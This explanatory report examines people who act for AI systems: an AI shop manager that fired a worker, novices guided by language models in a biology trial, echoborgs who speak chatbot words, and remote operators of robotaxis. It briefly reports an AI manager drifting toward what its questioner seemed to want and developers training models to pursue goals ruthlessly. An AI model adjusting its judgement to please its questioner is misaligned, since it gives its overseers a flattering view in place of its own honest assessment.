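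Luna's first recommendation was milder than its last, and in between it received new information and further prompting from a person. Language models tend to move towards what the person questioning them seems to want, so the prompting may have mattered as much as the information. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs says this is the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human employee, but admits that "we had to remind her to act".

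The worker would probably have lost the job even without Luna, since Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. But without the lab's prompts, Luna might have gone on overlooking the lateness. Luna's main effect seems to have been to delay the dismissal, so "AI fires human" overstates its role.

Human review may matter legally where laws restrict dismissal by software alone, but this review was also less independent than it sounds. The company that checked the recommendation had already asked Luna whether the worker was still a good fit, and prompted Luna again after it suggested a warning. A reviewer who had taken no part in those exchanges would have been a better safeguard.

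Luna moved much faster on the replacement, recommending a candidate who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview. Petersson worries less about this slow and forgetful manager than about its successors, because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. The part-timer who spoke to Pirate Wires was not worried. He called the job the easiest he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity", and was more concerned that the shop wasn't making money.

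All of this comes from one small company that benefits from the attention. Barmann calls the shop partly a stunt, and in September Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents. But the company also published the story of the lost handbook, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to sell such agents.

### How much skill written instructions can supply

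In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, which hired two baristas. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

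The baristas could correct Mona because they already knew how to cook. Someone who had never cooked might have put the eggs in the oven. This raises the question of how far any AI system's instructions can make up for skills that the people following them lack.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for things that people know how to do but cannot fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. The sociologist Harry Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody he spoke to had built one from published descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one work.

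An AI system that guides a novice has learned mostly from written material, which leaves out much of what skilled workers do with their hands. It also depends on the novice to report what is happening, and a novice may not know which details to mention. A beginner may tell the system that everything is fine when an experienced technician would notice that a liquid looks slightly wrong.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind Claude and ChatGPT, help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results is likely to come from the AI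 help.

The main result showed no such difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two nearly equal, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI help made people worse. Because almost everyone in both groups failed, the trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement in completion of the whole sequence.

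The separate tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI help raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm.

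If the factor really is 1.4, it could make people much more likely to finish longer jobs. If a job has n independent steps and a person succeeds at each with probability p, they complete the job with probability pⁿ. With three steps and p = 0.5, this is 12.5 per cent. If p rises by a factor of 1.4, to 0.7, it becomes about 34 per cent, nearly three times as high. The trial did not show such a large increase. The true gain per task may be smaller, the steps may not be independent, or too few people may have finished for the trial to detect the increase.

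In the trial, neither the internet nor the AI models of mid-2025 got most novices through the whole sequence. The results do not show how much of this failure came from missing tacit skill, because some novices may have asked poor questions, received wrong answers or run out of time. A third group with an experienced teacher at the bench would have helped separate these explanations. Newer models may do better, especially if they can watch the work through a camera and comment as it happens.

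The people who carry out an AI system's plans sometimes already have the skills they need. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang, Mitchener and colleagues describe a group of AI agents built at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. Robin searched the scientific literature for ways to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. Scientists tested the suggestions in the laboratory and returned the data, which Robin analysed before proposing further experiments. This work identified ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, as a candidate treatment.

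The experiments used cells, so they do not show that ripasudil helps patients. We also cannot compare Robin's success directly with the novices' failure, because Hong and colleagues measured whether people could complete set tasks, while the FutureHouse team reported one promising project and had no control group of scientists working without Robin. But the division of labour is clear. Robin could propose experiments without teaching the scientists how to do them, and the scientists could recognise a failed experiment before Robin drew wrong conclusions from its data.

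It may therefore be easier for a deployer to hire skilled people than to supply the skill through instructions. For example, when Luna needed its walls painted, it found painters on Yelp instead of sending a clerk step-by-step directions.

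## People who speak words chosen by a machine

Repeating someone else's words, which psychologists call speech shadowing, takes much less skill than painting a wall or running an experiment. Almost anyone who can hear and talk can learn to do it, so a machine can direct a person's speech more easily than their hands.

### How speech shadowing works

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, describe the equipment they use to secretly give a speaker someone else's words. A hidden microphone sends what the listener says to another room, where the source, who decides what to say, hears it and speaks a reply into a second microphone. A radio in the speaker's pocket receives the reply and passes it through a wire coil under the clothes to a flesh-coloured earpiece. The speaker repeats the words as they arrive.

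Gillespie and Corti (2016), in *The Body That Speaks*, put the delay for a practised speaker at about 250 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. The speaker therefore starts most sentences without knowing how they will end. The researchers' own expert speakers said they could keep this up for a long time because they didn't have to think about what to say.

Stanley Milgram, best known for his experiments on obedience, trained his cyranoids to speak this way. The name comes from the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet tells a handsome but inarticulate nobleman what to say to the woman he is courting. In one pilot study, Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers did not notice. He died in 1984 without formally publishing this work. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*,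 found that Milgram's only real attempt to publicise it was a speech he recorded for a conference.

Corti and Gillespie later repeated the pilots as controlled experiments at the London School of Economics. Forty people each talked for ten minutes with a man who either spoke for himself or repeated the words of a woman in another room. None of them thought he was repeating someone else's words. In a second experiment, 72 people in small groups interviewed a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor. In half the set-ups, the boy repeated the professor's words or the professor repeated the boy's. The vast majority still believed the person in front of them was speaking for himself.

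If the source is a computer program, Corti and Gillespie call the speaker an echoborg. Gillespie and Corti place both arrangements in a table of six combinations, pairing three kinds of body with two kinds of speech source.

| Body | Human source | Artificial source |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Teleoperated robot or android | Autonomous robot or android |
| Virtual | Avatar | Intelligent virtual agent |
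| Human | Cyranoid | Echoborg |

With the table, a researcher can study what the body contributes by keeping the source the same and changing only the body.

### The same chatbot on a screen and in a chair

Corti and Gillespie did this in three experiments in *A truly human interface* (2015). The first was a version of the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to say which is which. For ten minutes, 41 judges typed messages to another participant and to Cleverbot, a chatbot that drew its replies from its past conversations online. Twenty-one judges read the answers on a screen. The other 20 heard them from two women sitting opposite, one repeating Cleverbot's words and the other the participant's. The judges knew about this arrangement.

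All 21 judges who read the replies on a screen identified the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard a person speak them, a difference that chance could explain. But Cleverbot's average rating for human-likeness rose from 2.14 out of 10 on the screen to 4.05 when a woman spoke its words. The human participants' rating did not change significantly (8.76 on the screen and 8.15 when spoken). Corti and Gillespie suggest that the body matters less as the words improve. That may be right, but the human participants' rating was also close to 9 on the screen, which left it little room to rise.

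In the second experiment, the researchers told 58 people that their conversation partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. In fact, all the words came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read the words on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite a person who spoke them. The odds of believing this were 6.33 times as high with the speaker.

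The third experiment gave no warning. The researchers told 41 people that the study was about how strangers talk to each other, and used Cleverbot and two prize-winning chatbots, Mitsuku and Rose. Of the 21 people who read the replies on a screen, 14 said they felt they had talked to a computer or robot. Only three of the 20 who faced a person speaking them said this. With so few people the exact rate is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for three out of 20 is about 3 to 38 per cent), but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

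But 15 of the 20 suspected that the speaker was acting or following a script. They rated her as no more human-like than the screen (2.70 against 2.95) and felt less comfortable with her (3.44 against 5.52). *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, which appears to describe the same 41 participants, lists the words they used. The most common for the speaker were "awkward", "shy" and "introverted", while the most common for the screen was "computer". A few people described the speaker as autistic. Having a person speak the program's words did not improve the conversation, but it led listeners to attribute the program's failures to her personality.

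These primitive chatbots could not follow a conversation for more than a few turns or repair misunderstandings. A researcher also had to type the participants' spoken words into the program and read its replies to the speaker, causing average delays of roughly four to six seconds. One woman spoke all the chatbots' words in the second and third experiments, so her manner may explain part of the result.

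A current language model would change both sides of the comparison. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego reported that judges in a text-only Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. If readers rarely suspect the text, having a person speak it can't reduce suspicion much. Much of the awkwardness might disappear too. The echoborg experiments are good evidence that listeners assume the person talking to them chose the words, but they don't show how comfortable or convincing an echoborg would be today.

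### Courtrooms, consulting rooms and job interviews

In November 2026, the lawyer Tom Applewhite represented a man suing his former employer, United States Steel, in a federal court in East St Louis, Illinois. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that Applewhite consulted his phone before answering almost every question. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports that he said he had prepared the night before and that his AI system drew on a decade of case records. The judge told him to argue the case himself, but he kept reading out the system's answers, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*.

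In an order of 30 November, federal judge Rosenstengel wrote that Applewhite had been "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She did not sanction him, but she barred lawyers from using AI while presenting arguments to her. Davis (2026) reports in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* that Applewhite says he used AI responsibly.

Rosenstengel criticized Applewhite for showing "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the system's answers were accurate or served his client. The case is not evidence that the answers were wrong. She found no invented citations in the written submissions, and she said that her ruling against his client had nothing to do with AI.

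A London case from January 2026 looks more like Milgram's method. Laimonas Jakstys was giving evidence through an interpreter about who controlled a property company, and the judge noticed that he paused a lot before answering. A barrister heard interference and asked whether he was wearing smart glasses. He was, and after he took them off, a voice began to speak from the phone in his jacket. Legal Cheek's *Claimant caught using smart glasses during cross-examination* (2026) reports that he blamed the voice on ChatGPT. The judge did not believe him, found that somebody had been coaching him by phone and rejected all his evidence. Nobody established who the coach was or whether Jakstys repeated the coach's words exactly.

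The barrister Saara Idelbi warns in Phonandroid's *Lors d'un procès, il témoigne en répétant les réponses reçues*, a French news article, that the next coach will be an AI. She points out that radio interference gave Jakstys away, and that a language model sending text to a pair of glasses might not produce any. Both courts caught the speaker partly because of how he behaved before answering. Cases that nobody notices don't reach the newspapers, so we cannot estimate how common the practice is.

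Companies already sell software that tells people what to say during a conversation. In 2025, the start-up Cluely offered a program that follows a video call and displays suggested answers in a window the other party cannot see. Its co-founder Roy Lee had earlier built a similar tool for job interviews with technology companies.

*MIT Technology Review* reported that year on a therapy client in Los Angeles whose therapist accidentally shared his screen during an online session. The client watched him type what the client was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its replies. For the rest of the session, the client read ChatGPT's suggestions and said them before the therapist could.

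Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them a language model that suggested replies during text chats. With the model, the agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained the most. They could edit or ignore the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about people who only repeat a model's words.

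### A candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised that a chatbot would make the decisions if he won. He had built the chatbot, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), on ChatGPT. VIC would process the documents for each council meeting and decide how to vote, and Miller would attend, speak and sign.

Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can run for office, and a chatbot is not one. Local officials put Miller on the ballot under his own name, since he was the person who would hold the office. OpenAI cut off the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller switched to another version. He received 327 votes in the August primary and did not advance.

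The voters therefore never found out how the arrangement would have worked. Nobody could have forced Miller to keep his promise, and his vote would have counted legally even if he had ignored VIC. If he had passed on the chatbot's decisions faithfully, he could still have influenced them by choosing which documents to upload and how to word the question.

### What the speaker still contributes

Envisioning claims in a glossary entry that the human in an echoborg "contributes embodiment but not authorship", and calls that person a "biological loudspeaker".

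The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that we usually group together as "the speaker". The animator produces the sound, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the person the words commit to a position. When a press secretary reads out a minister's statement, the press secretary is the animator, the minister is the principal, and a colleague may be the author. An echoborg who repeats every word exactly is not the author, but a speaker can be the principal without being the author. Applewhite did not choose the words he read out, but he was addressing the court as his client's lawyer, and the judge was entitled to treat the arguments as his.

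Speakers usually add something to the words they are given. Gillespie and Corti note that the source of the words provides the content and grammar, while the speaker provides part of the vocal style and all of the gaze, facial expression, gesture and posture. A trained speaker can shake their head while repeating the word "no". These additions can change how a listener understands a sentence. For example, "I forgive you" may seem kind or sarcastic depending on the speaker's facial expression.

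Timing also matters. A pause before a thoughtful remark can make it seem more considered, but a pause before joining in with laughter seems odd. In the laboratory, listeners could attribute several seconds of silence to shyness, but the London judge found Jakstys's pauses suspicious.

Timing also limits how much a speaker can refuse to say. Someone who follows an earpiece a quarter of a second behind can stop mid-sentence but cannot approve the sentence before starting it. Applewhite had each answer on a screen and could have read it first. That gave him more control than an echoborg has, so the judge's complaint that he did not pause is fair. A written report allows even more time for checking, but using AI can still cause trouble later. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* concerns a witness who used ChatGPT to help create his report for a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

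Speakers who choose between suggestions contribute more. Milgram imagined a cyranoid who would listen to several experts and pick the advice worth repeating. The therapist who selected from ChatGPT's replies did something similar. ChatGPT wrote the sentences, but he decided which ones his client should hear, and such decisions are a large part of a therapist's work. He therefore deserved some of the credit or blame for the replies he chose.

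A speaker who repeats a model's words exactly did not write them, but may still have shaped their meaning, passed up a chance to refuse to say them, or taken on a commitment by saying them in a particular role.

It can also be hard to tell whose words a person is speaking. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) examined more than a million hours of recorded speech and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in spontaneous talk after its release in November 2022. Many of these speakers had probably picked up the words from ChatGPT or from other people, as people pick up expressions from television, rather than letting a model choose what they said.

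Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) argues that writing or speaking is often how we find out what we think. Its authors teach, and they are responding to students who often say they use AI because they have trouble expressing their thoughts. If this is right, a speaker who relays a model's answer may miss the chance to notice that they disagree with it. The idea fits with what the expert speakers said about not having to think, but it comes from classroom experience, and nobody measured this effect in the echoborg experiments.

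### Whether the listener should be told

One argument for disclosure is that listeners can find out little on their own, while the speaker knows a machine is choosing the words and could tell them in one sentence. Of the 20 unwarned people who met an echoborg, 17 did not say they had talked to a machine, even though its replies repeatedly failed to follow the topic.

Listeners often need to know when a machine is choosing a speaker's words, because they are judging the speaker as well as the words. An employer interviewing a programmer wants to learn what the programmer can do, and a barrister cross-examining a witness wants to test what the witness remembers. Futurism's *Man Caught Using Smart Glasses to Get Advice While Being Cross-Examined* quotes the London judge's finding that, without his glasses, Jakstys often "simply did not know what his reply should be". His earlier answers were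 poor evidence of what he knew, even if they may have sounded better.

Secrecy can also lead listeners to make more effort and lose privacy. Gillespie and Corti report that people try hardest to clear up misunderstandings when they are facing a human body and believe a human is choosing the words. Someone who hides a machine source gets this effort by deceiving the listener. The therapy client lost privacy when his therapist typed what he had said in confidence into a company's software without asking him.

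One objection is that politicians already use speechwriters and newsreaders already use teleprompters, without announcing it each time. But most adults know about these practices, and a prepared text can't answer questions. A journalist who wants to know whether a minister understands a policy can ask about it after the speech. If a model also supplies the minister's answers, the journalist can't tell from them whether the minister understands the policy.

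A second objection is that no clear line separates help from authorship. If everyone who had rehearsed with a chatbot or picked up one of its phrases had to say so, listeners would hear so many announcements that they would learn to ignore them. This is a good argument against requiring people to announce every use of AI, but a much weaker one against requiring it only when a model supplies the answers during the conversation.

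Disclosure can also harm the speaker. Someone with a speech impairment, or someone working in a second language, may use a model to find words for thoughts that are entirely their own. Having to announce this may force them to reveal a disability, and listeners may discount what they say. An exception for people who decide on the content themselves would meet much of this concern, though listeners would have to take their word for it. Applewhite made a related argument, that AI could help employees take on companies with far more money. That is a reason to let lawyers use such tools, but they can do so without hiding it, and he admitted using AI when the judge asked.

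Researchers sometimes need to delay disclosure to study unwarned listeners. Corti and Gillespie had approval from an ethics board and explained everything afterwards. In the third experiment, they asked participants whether they would object to a close friend or relative taking part, and none did. But these participants had spent ten minutes in small talk with a stranger, so their answers are weak evidence of how someone would feel after months of therapy.

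Existing law may not cover people who speak a machine's words. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Someone who hears a model's words from another person is arguably not interacting directly with the system. If so, a company could have to tell website visitors that they are using a chatbot, but not tell callers that an employee is reading them the same chatbot's answers.

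Disclosure doesn't solve everything either. Rosenstengel knew what Applewhite was doing and still objected, because she expected a lawyer to use his own judgement. Cheyenne's voters knew about VIC, and most of them voted for someone else. But the judge could ban the practice, and voters could reject it, only because they knew about it.

A sensible rule would require speakers to disclose that a model is supplying their answers live if the listener is relying on the speaker's own knowledge, judgement or feeling. A therapist would have to tell the client, and should do so before the client begins to talk. A support agent who reads out a refund policy would not need to mention the model, because the customer only needs the policy to be correct.

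## Remote operators who help vehicles and robots

A remote operator helps a vehicle or robot from somewhere else, sometimes from another continent. In remote assistance, the operator answers a query from the machine or suggests a course, and the machine keeps control of its movements. For example, an operator might answer a query from a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, about which lane is closed. In teleoperation, the operator controls the movements directly, for example by wearing a headset and moving their own arms to move a robot's arms.

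Companies differ on whether remote workers can drive their vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles on US roads about their remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate one remotely. Tesla replied that its operators can drive a car remotely as a last resort. The table below combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

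| Company | The most a remote worker can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
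| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Suggest a path, or move a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo says it has never used teleoperation, but one of its tools comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can remotely move it forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, workers had used this tool only in training.

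### One request from a robotaxi

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. At the car's request, a remote worker, whom Waymo calls an agent, can say which lane the cones are meant to close. Agents do not watch the cars between requests. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, the software sends a request for help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent who has passed a test for that type of question.

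The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Some requests need only a yes or no, or a check on whether the cabin is clean. For harder ones, the agent can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or draw a suggested path for the car.

The software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. According to the letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

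What a car does when no agent answers depends on the situation. If it loses its connection, it is supposed to keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that a car that asks for confirmation at an intersection with dark traffic lights waits for the agent. In that case the human is in the loop, although Waymo generally describes its agents as advisers.

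Some problems need a person at the scene. Waymo can send roadside staff to fetch a car, but they may not be the first to arrive. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a local police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. These preliminary findings are from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport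 accidents.

Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. This seems right for advice like the answer about the bus. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But this car's software could not settle the question about the bus reliably and referred it to a remote operator, so it had little to check the operator's answer against.

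A second agent could confirm any answer that would send a car past a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly approved passing once in 100 requests, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. The real benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear video are likely to make the same mistake. The second check would also double the work and might keep the car waiting a few more seconds, but the added safety would be worth it.

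The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. Neither seems likely to explain what happened. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the bus was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so people with a direct view of it did no better.

Remote workers are probably not the whole problem either. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said the corrected version had reached all affected cars by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after that. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore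 opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction works.

### How many machines one person can help

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University helped develop the measure in the early 2000s. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then spends helping it:

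fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one machine works alone, the operator can help others. If a machine runs for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help 30/2 = 15 other machines before the first needs attention again. Counting the first machine, one operator can handle 16.

Sixteen machines is the maximum for one operator. Together they need 32 minutes of help in each 32-minute cycle, so the operator is busy every minute. This works only if the machines need help one after another at perfect intervals. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

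We can estimate the wait with a standard queueing model in which machines need help at random times and the length of each interaction varies around the two-minute average. With 16 machines, a machine waits about five and a half minutes on average for help. With eight, the average wait falls to about 1.3 minutes, but the operator is idle half the time, so a company that wants quick responses has to pay for idle time.

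Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, seems to have left some of this slack. In November 2023, its chief executive Kyle Vogt said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. By the formula, one person could then handle at most 25 to 50 cars. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

Waymo treats its ratio of vehicles to agents as confidential, but it has published enough for a rough estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that as of 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The letter of the same date puts the fleet at "over 3,000" and states that about half the agents are in the Philippines.

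The 70 agents can keep up with the 3,000 cars only if the average car needs help for no more than one minute in 43. The limit may be looser, since some cars are parked or charging at any moment. But some agents deal with collisions and emergency services, which leaves fewer for ordinary questions.

Waymo also reduces waiting by sharing agents across the whole fleet and sending each request to whoever is free. If each agent looked after a fixed group of cars, one could have a queue while another sat idle. With many agents and unrelated requests, busy moments in one city tend to coincide with quiet moments in another.

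In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 vehicles. At the same ratio of agents to vehicles, it would need about 470 agents on duty, though Waymo expects the rate of requests to fall.

### When many cars ask at once

The formula and the queueing model both assume that machines need help independently of one another. That assumption failed in the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out almost a third of the city.

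The first traffic lights went dark around noon. For several hours, the cars handled the intersections as four-way stops, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. The backlog of requests began to build at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

In its filing to the commission, Waymo counted 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. Some of these stops had causes other than waiting for agents, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of those waits.

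The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That cannot be right if only 829 were in the area, and the authority seems to have counted stops as vehicles. Its figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand is more convincing, because Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of the stops, which leaves at most 63.

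If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, and 70 agents had taken 30 seconds over each request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. By then, the first cars could have reached another dark intersection and asked again. The agents also had cars in other cities to help.

Stopped cars can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. An agent who handles one car's request at a time may not see that the car behind it has to move first.

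According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) partly supports him. It says the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. Although such checks can make individual cars safer, they can also block traffic across a city if hundreds of cars need them at once.

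Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It has also added a way to notify cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a flood would lead cars to send different requests, and Waymo cannot prepare answers to all of them.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules requiring companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Spare staff could deal with questions that nobody predicted, but companies would have to pay them through months when nothing happened, so few are likely to employ enough of them voluntarily.

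Cruise had an earlier problem that more staff would not have solved. In August 2023, about ten of its cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise blamed crowds at a music festival elsewhere in the city for overloading the mobile network that connected the cars to its remote workers.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). It began to move before any remote worker had assessed the scene, when it should have waited. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

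### Delay and distance

At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 13.9 metres per second, so an operator whose video is delayed by 0.2 seconds sees the vehicle about 2.8 metres behind its real position. If the operator's command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the vehicle, it travels about 5.6 metres during the two delays, not counting the operator's reaction time. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the vehicle travels only 0.9 metres during the video delay, which is a good reason for such a limit.

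Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets such a limit for remote assistance. It still objects to Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, partly because messages take longer to reach them. Waymo replies that the route through the network affects delay more than physical distance does, since its US centres have the same delay even though they are more than 1,000 miles apart.

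The senator's office is right that the overseas connection is slower, by 100 milliseconds each way. This would matter if the agent were driving the car, because at 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres in that time. It matters much less when the agent only gives advice, because the exchange takes seconds, most of which the agent probably spends looking at the scene and deciding, and the car keeps monitoring the road throughout.

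But Waymo's figures are medians, so half of all messages take longer. Markey had also asked for the worst case, which the letter does not give. A connection that is usually fast but occasionally freezes could be more dangerous than one that is always slightly slow.

### Licences, training and secrecy

Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not a US one. Markey's office calls this an "unprecedented safety risk" because the agents may not know US road rules. The concern is reasonable because US drivers, for example, often have to stop for a school bus even when approaching from the opposite direction, and a driver from a country without this rule may not expect it.

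Waymo says that it teaches overseas agents local road rules, tests all agents on each type of request and retrains them every six months. It could learn more about an agent from a good test on school buses than from a licence obtained 20 years earlier. But outsiders cannot see how hard Waymo's tests are, whereas they know roughly what a US driving test covers. The mistake in Michigan suggests that working in the US is not enough.

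Working conditions vary too. Aurora's remote workers have 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work for less than eight hours, with ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Without federal standards, each company decides how much training and rest is enough.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count in different ways. May Mobility has a point, since a question about a dirty seat differs from one about a school bus. A regulator could fix this by defining what counts, as California's commission has done for stops of two minutes or more. Until then, nobody outside the companies can work out whether they have enough staff for an ordinary evening or for a blackout.

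### Whether advice can amount to driving

The companies mainly argue that remote workers only advise. If so, a slow or mistaken answer should rarely cause a crash, because the software remains responsible for avoiding one. Waymo commissioned an independent audit of its remote assistance, described in Waymo (2025). According to its letter, the auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. But the auditor applied an industry group's best-practice guide, and critics dispute the industry's definition.

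In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a person doesn't need an accelerator to be a driver, and that providing a single input can be enough. He suggests that a Waymo car could count as Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it requests help, and then return to Level 4. On the driving automation scale from SAE, an engineering body, Level 2 means a human must supervise and remains the driver. Level 4 means the system drives itself, only in certain areas or conditions, without needing a human to take over.

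The Austin case supports Koopman to some extent. The agent did not touch the controls, but the car was stationary before the agent answered and moved afterwards. But a passenger who tells a driver that the way is clear may also be wrong, and we would not usually say that the passenger was driving. A human driver can look again, however, whereas the car had requested help because its sensors had not settled the matter.

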